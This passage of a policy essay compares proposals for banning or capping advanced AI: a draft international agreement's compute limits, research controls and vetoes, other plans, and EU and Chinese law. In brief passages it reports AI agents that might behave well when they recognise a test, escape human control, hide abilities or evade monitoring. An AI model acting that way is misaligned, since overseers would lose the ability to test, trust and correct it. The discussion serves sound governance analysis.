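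Article VII addresses a different kind of doubt, about whether somebody is following the rules. If the technical body concludes that it cannot be sufficiently sure how a large cluster of chips is being used, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep confirming that they stay off. This could end even a harmless activity. A hospital group that ran an approved scan reader on chips that nobody could monitor would lose the service, because inspectors could not rule out a hidden training run. Similarly, Article VI requires a chip factory that nobody can track to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues present monitoring as what allows the world to keep using AI chips at all, since the alternative they discuss is to shut down production or destroy the existing stock.

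Even so, the chips keep running until the technical body reaches its conclusion. If that conclusion counts as a decision, any Council member can veto it. Read literally, the draft would let the United States keep an American data centre running even if Chinese inspectors could not verify it.

### Research that might advance general abilities

Research is harder to restrict than large training runs because it leaves fewer traces and its consequences are harder to foresee. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them unavoidable, because better methods would gradually make any limit on computing ineffective.

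Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It covers better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over computers outside monitored facilities, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body's Research Controls division, which has a representative from every member state, classifies this research as controlled or banned. Controlled research can continue if the home state monitors it and makes it available for review. Banned research must stop, and members may not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft gives no criterion for choosing between the classes, and one of the drafters admitted in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the article's details.

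The draft restricts training methods only if they would "significantly increase" abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. This defines research by its result, which nobody knows until the work is done, so the lawyer's objection to outcome definitions applies here too. The text and the commentary also differ on what is covered. The definition of frontier methods excludes prompting (wording the instructions to a finished model) because it does not change the model's weights. But according to the commentary, the ban should also cover advances in the algorithms for running models. A procedure that made a finished model reason better without retraining it might be allowed or restricted, depending on which passage a state cited.

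The draft lacks precise wording on such questions, so it relies on Research Controls to resolve them as they come up. In a comment on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a reader who works in Tokyo defends this approach. The reader says that Japan's tax authority keeps its limits ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. The reader finds it much more willing than Western tax authorities to punish companies that go right up to the limit. This seems a fair reply to the lawyer, but the approach depends on an authority that companies respect and cannot overrule. Research Controls would have to answer to two rival governments, either of which could overrule it.

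### What remains free

The draft is not a default ban throughout, because its rules differ in what happens if the authority never answers.

| Activity | If the authority never answers |
|---|---|
| Training above the upper limit | It may not start |
| Medium-sized training | It may not start |
| Small training runs | They may start, and the developer need not ask |
| Running existing models on monitored chips | It may continue |
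| Research on a specific application that does not advance general abilities | It may go ahead |
| Research that might advance general abilities | The draft does not say |
| Selling AI chips to another member state | The sale has to wait, though the seller can expect approval |
| Selling chip-making equipment to another member state | The sale has to wait, and the Executive Council must agree to it |

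Most people who use AI would notice little at first, because existing services could continue. The draft encourages research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body can also create carve-outs for training in areas such as safety evaluation, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can permit a supervised run above the upper limit, or it can create a presumption that the technical body will approve medium-sized runs of a certain kind. This presumption comes closer to permitting those medium-sized runs by default, though developers still need the body's approval.

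These freedoms help most with clearly harmless work. A company that retrains its scan reader on new images with a familiar technique would probably fall under the medical carve-out. A hospital team with a new technique would gain less, because the carve-out text concerns the size and approval of training runs, while the permitted list applies to every run above the lower limit. A medical purpose would not be enough unless the technical body also made an exception to the list.

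### One unclear project from question to appeal

Suppose the university team that wants to read chest scans with a third of the computing is in Canada, and that Canada has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Executive Council. To find out whether its method is restricted, the team asks the agency that Article IX requires Canada to have, which explains the rules to researchers and punishes violations. The agency forwards the question to Research Controls.

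The draft sets no deadline for the answer and no rule on whether the team may continue in the meantime. Article VIII formally forbids only restricted research, so the team could carry on at its own risk. But Canada must impose penalties severe enough to deter violations, and the university's lawyers would probably tell the team to wait. An unclear rule can therefore work as an unintended default ban for a cautious institution, while a less cautious company might finish the work before the answer arrived.

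Research Controls then has to decide whether a threefold saving is dramatic. Scher and colleagues assume that computing needs fall threefold every year anyway, so the method is worth roughly one year of ordinary progress. Even that may be significant, because the draft is trying to stop ordinary progress. No one knows yet whether the saving would hold in a large general-purpose model.

If the division classes the method as unrestricted, the team can continue. If it classes the method as Controlled, the team can continue while Canada monitors the work and shares it with the division. If it classes the method as Banned, the team must stop the work and can no longer teach or publish the method. The draft also requires each state to set up secure arrangements for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries, so the team's existing results would be handled under those arrangements.

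If the United States suspected that something Canada allowed violated the agreement, it could notify Canada, the Director-General and the Executive Council under Article XI. Canada would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time allowed by the treaty banning chemical weapons. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could take the matter to the Executive Council, which can call for documents and closed technical meetings. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make Canada give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft sets no deadline for the ruling, and a finding against Canada would need China's consent. A finding against the United States or China would need the accused government's own consent, because the draft does not exclude it from the decision.

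Article XI would help the team much less if Research Controls had banned its method by mistake. Only states can start the procedure, and it is designed for complaints about another state, not about a ruling by the technical body. The team could ask Research Controls to move the method from Banned to Controlled, or to remove the restriction. It would need new evidence, but the ban would have stopped the experiments that could supply it. Canada could support the request through its representative in the division, but could not prevent the United States or China from vetoing the change.

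### Thirty days for the director, a veto for two governments

Where waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), such a change can last up to thirty days before it needs the Executive Council's approval. The United States and China must both agree to keep it. Ordinary changes by the technical body appear to stand unless either country objects.

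Because the director can act only against a security risk, this power is mainly useful for forbidding things. Hardly anyone could argue that security requires allowing a better scan reader immediately. A mistaken emergency ban would end after a month unless both governments wanted to keep it, which limits the harm fairly well. The draft does not specify whether the director may issue the same ban again on the thirty-first day.

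A mistake in the permanent rules would be much harder to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that experts conclude the Canadian team's method is harmless, and each of the two governments has a 70 per cent chance of accepting this. If they decide independently, the chance that both accept it and the ban ends is 49 per cent. If the Executive Council grew to five members, as the draft allows, the chance would drop to 17 per cent. Real governments watch each other's decisions, which could lower the chance further, since a government might withhold its consent to a harmless method until its rival approved something in return.

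The veto can equally keep a wrongful permission in place. If the technical body wanted to remove a dangerous technique from the permitted list, a government whose companies relied on it could object, and the technique would be allowed again once any emergency measure expired. The procedure therefore favours whichever rule is already in force. The draft's caution comes from its defaults, which forbid new techniques in medium-sized runs but allow research that nobody has thought to restrict.

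Scher and colleagues like that neither the United States nor China can relax the agreement alone under short-term pressure. They also want careful review of major changes, partly because overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit. But a veto can prevent such restrictions only before they become permanent.

### Born secret

The main precedent for the research restrictions is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act restricted all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published safely. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because, unlike most official secrets, it becomes secret without an official deciding that it should be. It is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works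 alone and has never seen a government document.

This is a default ban on information. Congress relaxed it in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry, which required sharing some of the restricted data. The National Nuclear Security Administration now makes the everyday decisions about what remains restricted, and Scher and colleagues want Research Controls to do the same for AI.

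Courts have never settled whether the rule is compatible with the American constitution's protection of free speech. The best opportunity came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from unclassified sources and interviews. The government obtained a court order that stopped publication for about six months. After a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information, little secrecy was left to protect, and the government dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. *The Progressive* then published the article.

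The case is at best mixed evidence for the draft. The government temporarily stopped a magazine from printing something its author had worked out independently. But it controlled only the publisher it had taken to court, and a single publication elsewhere defeated the purpose. A harmless article that the government wrongly suppressed would have suffered the same delay. An AI ban would also have to cover many more people than the early nuclear programme did. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They use precedents to show that governments can adopt such rules, but concede that this does not prove the rules will work.

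The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is also an American model, but a milder one. It lets agencies issue a secrecy order when an inventor applies for a patent that affects national security. The inventor may be unable to publish or even use the invention, and the government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. Inventions are unrestricted until an official acts, so the Act permits by default. Article VIII falls between the two American laws. It can restrict a discovery before anyone has classified it, but only if the discovery would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and whether it would do either is often disputed.

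### Other ways to define the forbidden activity

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a British campaign group's plan to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. According to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), the plan's safety conditions are that no AI may improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of its environment, or be unbounded, and that general intelligence must stay below a superhuman level. The *Critique* describes these conditions as fairly burdensome and likely to be unpopular.

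The argument was mostly about the ban on AIs that improve other AIs, which a critic thought would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The reply was that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning programs found by an automated search using mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. This excludes most ordinary software. But the critic pointed out that the weights of a system like ChatGPT come from such a search, so the definition still includes nearly all the AI that people find useful. The Canadian team could invent its method by hand without breaking the rule, but it might break the rule if it asked a chatbot to improve the training code.

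ControlAI, the group behind the plan, has also outlined a licensing scheme that is more permissive towards applications. A developer that builds on a licensed model would get automatic approval if its application did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. This would reduce the regulator's work in harmless cases, but somebody would still have to judge what counts as a significant increase. The regulator could still ban particular dangerous behaviours, even in models below the size thresholds.

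*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two co-authors, defines the forbidden activity by what a system is built to do. It proposes to stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to reach a goal over a long period. Such an agent might find that it could pursue its goal better if people could not interfere. Cohen and his co-authors do not think testing can solve this problem, because an agent able to escape human control may behave well when it recognises a test, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would be dangerous. The ban would cover a relatively narrow class of systems, but it would be very strict, since developers could not get permission by passing a safety test.

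A scan reader would be outside that class because it makes no plans. The Canadian team's method probably would be too, although someone else could later use it to train a planning agent. The proposal avoids the wrongful ban that the draft agreement might impose on the team, but it risks letting general progress continue until a forbidden agent became cheap to build. To reduce that risk, the proposal would also have governments control the resources needed to build such agents. There would still be disputes about what counts as a long-term plan or a sufficiently capable agent.

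Keep The Future Human, a plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would forbid only systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Systems with two of these features would need careful management. This would allow powerful tools, such as a general system that answers questions but does not act by itself. However, developers have good commercial reasons to add the third feature, and a regulator would need to notice when they did.

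The Statement on Superintelligence, which the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, contains almost no definitions. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. This is a default ban with a clear burden of proof, because the prohibition continues if the evidence never arrives. But the Statement does not specify any earlier step that a developer must avoid, or who would decide whether a consensus exists. The lawyer calls talk of an AGI ban without such definitions useful rhetoric. That seems a reasonable description of the Statement, which had to be short enough for many people to sign.

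| Proposal | What it mainly forbids | The scan-reading team's method |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Large training runs, unlisted techniques in medium-sized runs, and research that advances general abilities | Unclear, and forbidden in medium-sized runs until listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | AIs that improve AIs, can escape, are unbounded or have superhuman general intelligence | Probably free, unless the team uses AI to develop it |
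| Cohen and co-authors | Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Probably free |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Unclear |

### How the ban would end

The draft agreement has no expiry date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the halt, although the accompanying text suggests some. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend, might first have to build a record of solving problems over several years and agree on which methods work. There might also have to be strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and think the halt could last for decades.

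People who favour a controlled slowdown object that this is not an exit plan. They agree that the world might need decades, but think nobody knows that it will. They would continue to build stronger models as long as researchers could confidently control them, and then use those models to work on alignment. In their view, the draft's restrictions on AI research would prolong the halt, because alignment researchers learn a great deal from experiments on capable systems and could use such systems as assistants. They also worry that a halt of several decades would collapse before achieving its purpose. When some of them played out such regimes in simulation games, the regimes often broke down.

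Defenders of the draft reply that the Executive Council could lift restrictions step by step once researchers make a convincing case for safety. People would know much more by then, so a detailed exit test written today would be mostly guesswork. The Council could also approve extra computing for specific safety experiments, and the draft already mentions safety evaluations as a possible exemption. Scher and colleagues add that the first AIs able to do alignment research might be either too weak to solve the hard problems or too dangerous to trust. They would rather prepare for a long halt and shorten it later than find that the halt they planned was too short.

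The reply is partly convincing, because a fixed test could become obsolete as quickly as any other technical definition. But it depends on the Council acting on good evidence, and lifting the ban would need the agreement of both the United States and China. A government that had fallen behind in AI might prefer to keep the ban even after most scientists considered it unnecessary. Under the draft, all members can discuss how the agreement is working at a review conference every three years, but only the Council decides on amendments. A member can leave with a year's notice, but it must then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, so leaving does not free it to build advanced AI.

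Setting an end date for the ban would avoid some of these difficulties. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. If a ban expired on a fixed date unless every major power renewed it, no government could prolong it needlessly on its own. But any one of them could end it by refusing to renew it, even if no one had learned how to build superintelligence safely.

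## Numerical limits set with a safety margin

Inspectors need a limit they can check before a training run starts. The draft agreement mainly limits training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers already have to estimate this number beforehand to book chips, which isn't true of a model's abilities. Inspectors can compare the estimate with the number of chips and the planned hours. Compute was also a fair guide to danger in 2025, because more capable general-purpose models generally needed larger training runs.

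### Why the limit lies below the danger point

Nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. As an invented example, suppose a regulator's best guess is 10^26 FLOP, with about a one-in-three chance that the guess is wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve over powers of ten, and the regulator again accepts at most a 0.2 per cent chance of danger, the limit should be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 760 times below the best guess. If research reduced the typical error to a factor of about three, the limit could rise to about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 28 times below the best guess.

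This distance is the safety margin. A wide margin leads to many wrongful bans, since most runs just above the limit would have been harmless. The calculation also treats all runs as equally useful, but large runs are probably more useful, which is a reason to set the limit somewhat higher.

Scher and colleagues chose an upper limit at which they expect models to be harmless with 2025 methods, without specifying the point at which models become dangerous. They want the safety margin to also cover some improvement in those methods.

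### The limits in the draft agreement

| Limit | What the draft requires above it | Time to reach it on sixteen H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP for a training run | The developer needs approval | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model | The developer may not do it | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP for a training run | The developer may not do it | 2 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The owner must keep the chips in a monitored facility | Does not apply |

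An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, or 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them therefore perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second,

and need 10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the lowest limit. The figure of 990 trillion is the chip's top speed with 16-bit numbers, and real training runs never keep the chips fully busy. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so chips that work at half of that higher speed give the same result.

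The size limit on clusters is supposed to make forbidden training impractical on unmonitored chips. This works fairly well for training new models, because few people would wait two years for a run to finish, but less well for further training of existing ones. Anyone can download a model whose weights are public, and sixteen unmonitored chips would exceed the 10^23 limit in less than eleven weeks.

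The upper limit is low enough that several well-known models exceed it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's openly downloadable gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. The draft would let people keep using existing models, partly because nobody can recall weights that are already public, but it would forbid training another model of that size. None of the three has caused a catastrophe, so with hindsight a ban on training them would probably have been wrongful. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in later years to be more capable than these, possibly much more.

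### How better methods use up the margin

If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, what takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22, a hundredth as much, after t years, where

3^t = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2.

If training becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, better methods will make it dangerous at the draft's upper limit after 4.2 years, even if nobody changes or breaks the limit. If it becomes dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, the margin lasts only 2.1 years. Better methods would also let a developer who needs no approval match today's largest permitted model in a week on sixteen chips.

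The technical body could lower the limits threefold each year to keep up. But the largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from sixteen chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The drafters therefore also restrict research into better methods. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last 11 years. For it to last 25 years, the restrictions would have to hold progress to about 20 per cent a year. Since the drafters think the halt might need to last for decades, the research restrictions have to work extremely well, or the technical body has to keep lowering the limits anyway.

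A sudden advance could give less warning than steady progress does. The transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress in one step, and a comparable invention could use up much of the safety margin before inspectors noticed. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that the limits would not affect it.

### Is threefold still the right figure?

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023. But the margin depends heavily on where the true rate lies in the published range.

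| Improvement in methods each year | Basis | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the range for 2012–2023 | 7.9 |
| 2.7-fold | Central estimate for 2012–2023 | 4.7 |
| 3-fold | Draft agreement | 4.2 |
| 6.3-fold | Fast end of the range for 2012–2023 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | Highest figure in *The Closing Window* | 1.1 |

Better methods have helped very small training runs much less than large ones, so the lowest limit may hold longer than the table implies. But most of the newest evidence suggests that limits will hold for less time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general ability has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examine how well 13 OpenAI models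 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and that month.

Neither figure can simply replace the threefold rate, because both combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. Outsiders can't separate the two without knowing how much computing each model took, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic is one exception. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. They include some that were among the most capable in the world.

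That is uncomfortably close to the draft's upper limit. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could stay within the 10^24 limit and train a model that matches a 10^25 model after about two years and a 10^26 model after 4.2 years. If methods now improve faster than that, as seems likely, the limits Scher and colleagues chose in 2025 leave less time than they calculated.

### When existing models do the research

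A limit on training doesn't affect models that already exist. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that these models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. The draft therefore lets people keep running them on monitored chips. But if a model can invent better training methods, running it can also bring superintelligence closer.

Evidence from late 2026 makes the 2025 judgement hard to rely on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes to publish how much of the company's research AI performs. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early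 as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further training could turn 2026 models into superhuman AI researchers without another large initial training run.

These are partly forecasts, and partly statements by companies about their own products. Even if AI did a large share of the research, that would not prove that research goes much faster, because the steps left to humans might slow everything down. A default ban is supposed to deal with this kind of doubt, but in practice the draft lets the models run by default. Article VIII would still forbid some of the research, whether a person or a model did it. Inspectors would have great trouble enforcing this, because it is much easier to detect that a company is training a new model than to find out what a finished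 one is working on.

Scher and colleagues write that governments must stop before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards they would need more invasive controls on its use. The exemption covers whatever models exist when the agreement takes effect, so it becomes riskier with every year of negotiation.

### Two proposals that also limit use

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, but states would have to prohibit possessing and using models above it, as well as developing them. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. The treaty would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence directly, regardless of how much compute they need.

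This would wrongly ban many activities. A hospital that used DeepSeek-R1 to summarise patient records would have to stop, although the model already exists and the hospital isn't developing anything. The lower limit would also burden small projects, because sixteen H100 chips reach 10^21 FLOP in about 17 hours. A developer who trained a scan-reading model on those chips for two days would need no approval under the draft agreement but would have to demonstrate safeguards under the treaty.

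The treaty could also wrongly permit dangerous models, because it has no restrictions on research into better methods. It relies on states meeting at least once a year to review the upper limit. That might be enough if methods improved threefold between meetings, but not if they improved sixtyfold. Its definition of FLOP also has a loophole, because it counts only operations with 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and could argue that most of their computing does not count.

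*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing used to train and operate AI, so that no system becomes too powerful or works too fast. Security features built into the chips could help enforce both caps. The cap on operation addresses a weakness that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies in many AI laws, which are based on the assumption that ability comes from larger training runs and so miss what a finished model gains by reasoning for longer.

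Aguirre's caps would let a hospital use a large existing model that stayed below them. Without exceptions, however, they could wrongly stop a very large system that only simulated the climate. They could also wrongly allow an efficient system that was autonomous, general and highly intelligent but needed little computing. Aguirre would make developers of such systems strictly liable for harm and require extensive safety guarantees for the most dangerous ones. Liability would come too late if the harm was irreversible, so a regulator would need to recognise these systems beforehand. The plan restricts ordinary users less than Miotti's treaty does, but relies more on the regulator's judgement.

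### Limits on what a model can predict

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on measuring the models themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. Pachocki had suggested a way to measure this about a week earlier.

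The measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

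Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the loss of OpenAI's models falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Under a default ban, companies would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The ban would require quick decisions. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, up from about 0.022 before, so crossing that range now takes under seven weeks instead of 11 months.

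A limit on loss has a big advantage over a limit on compute, because it still caps how good a model can be when training becomes more efficient. If someone finds a way to train with a third of the compute, developers under a compute limit can build a better model, whereas those under a loss limit can only build the same model with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who considers perplexity the better guide for this reason.

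On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but raised three objections to relying on loss alone. He points out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward it for solving problems well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined test of ability, according to 凤凰网. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A falling limit would therefore stop GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable.

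Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is, especially since a limit would push companies to put more effort into the later stage.

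That shift of effort is another of Kaplan's objections. Reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk that models pursue unintended goals, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A compute limit avoids this gap because it also counts the operations in reinforcement learning. The two kinds of limit would therefore work better together than alone, though neither restricts how long a finished model may reason.

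Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would give it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, however capable the model was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a more ordinary change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, was an attempt to cheat.

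Honest companies can also be hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to guess, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is not hard, and Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could test every company on the same data.

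They are more worried about the research that a perplexity limit would still allow. Companies would keep discovering methods they could not yet use in a larger model, and progress could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time, but they also want restrictions on such research. Pachocki's post does not specify who would judge whether a company had kept its promise.

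Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators fear, but nobody can take them until the model exists. Kaplan suggests combining them with a waiting period after training, during which the company would not use the new model to develop more advanced AI. That would give testers time to examine the model, provided it was safe to keep and did not hide its abilities.

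## Where current AI laws put the default

The limits on computing and prediction error are still proposals. Under the laws in force in December 2026, almost anyone may train a model of any size. Most restrictions apply when a company sells the model, offers it to the public or ships advanced chips abroad. Some are default bans, but only on particular products and sales.

### The European Union's closed list

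The EU AI Act generally allows whatever it does not restrict, although people often claim the opposite. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a fixed list of practices in Article 5 and puts duties on high-risk systems, systems that might deceive people, and general-purpose models. Systems outside these categories face no new requirements, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act also stops member states from restricting AI, except where it explicitly allows them to. The French parliament, for example, normally could not impose its own default ban on an uncategorised kind of AI that it thought was too uncertain to allow.

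The original Article 5 listed eight prohibited practices, including social scoring, inferring employees' emotions, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet. Most of the bans are conditional. Manipulation, for example, is illegal only if it distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority must show this before it can fine the maker of a persuasive chatbot, so the company benefits from any doubt. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) also describes the article's restrictions as limited in scope.

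The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) call for borderline cases to be assessed individually. An employer who uses software to infer workers' emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's contract ruled out that use. A laboratory may experiment with subliminal techniques, because the AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A city that tests live facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival is not exempt, because the test takes place in real-world conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a company can go ahead with a doubtful product at its own risk. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious company may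 treat the product as forbidden.

One entry on the list works as a default ban. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places unless they have one of a few permitted purposes, a national law allows it, and a court or independent authority approves. Except in emergencies, they have to wait for that approval.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the AI Act's list of bans to systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the new bans took effect on 2 December. By then such apps were already in widespread use. The weakness of a closed list is that the Act allows a new harm until lawmakers add it.

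The new bans also apply to general-purpose image generators. A company may not market one without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company therefore has to build the safeguards before release and be ready to show that they work, which is close to a default ban with a modest standard of proof. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for models that might help someone make a biological weapon. It would be harder to apply because a tester can see at once whether a model has produced a forbidden image, but may not be able to tell whether its advice would help a novice build a weapon.

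### High-risk systems and large models

High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as hiring. Before selling one, the provider must set up risk management, control the quality of its data, document the system, arrange human oversight and ensure that the system is accurate and secure. These rules put the burden of proof on the provider in principle, but for most stand-alone systems, providers assess their own compliance and don't need an authority's approval. A provider may also decide that a system in a sensitive field poses too little risk to count as high-risk. It must then register the system and record its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see, but it can start selling without their approval.

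A stricter rule that is older than the AI Act applies to software that reads hospital scans. European medical device law normally requires an independent body to certify such software before anyone sells it.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027, but the European Union postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Companies can keep selling in the meantime, whereas a default ban would have made them wait for the missing standards.

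General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the upper limit in the draft agreement. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but it must prove this. If it fails, the only consequence is that the extra duties still apply. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act relies on control after release for systems that the draft agreement would stop before training.

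### China's filing requirement

China comes closer to a default ban on releasing AI, though only for services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. Under the older algorithm rules that the Measures refer to, filing is a notification that a company can send up to ten working days after launch. But for generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has in practice made companies wait to launch until it accepts the filing. By the end of March 2025 it had accepted 346 services. Companies that build an application on an accepted model can use a simpler registration.

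A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 sets an unusually concrete standard of proof. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The last requirement limits an error similar to banning an activity that should be allowed.

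But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and the violation of other people's rights, so a model that can escape human control could still pass. The Measures also exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train its largest model without filing anything, and so could the university team with its new training method.

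### American controls on AI chips

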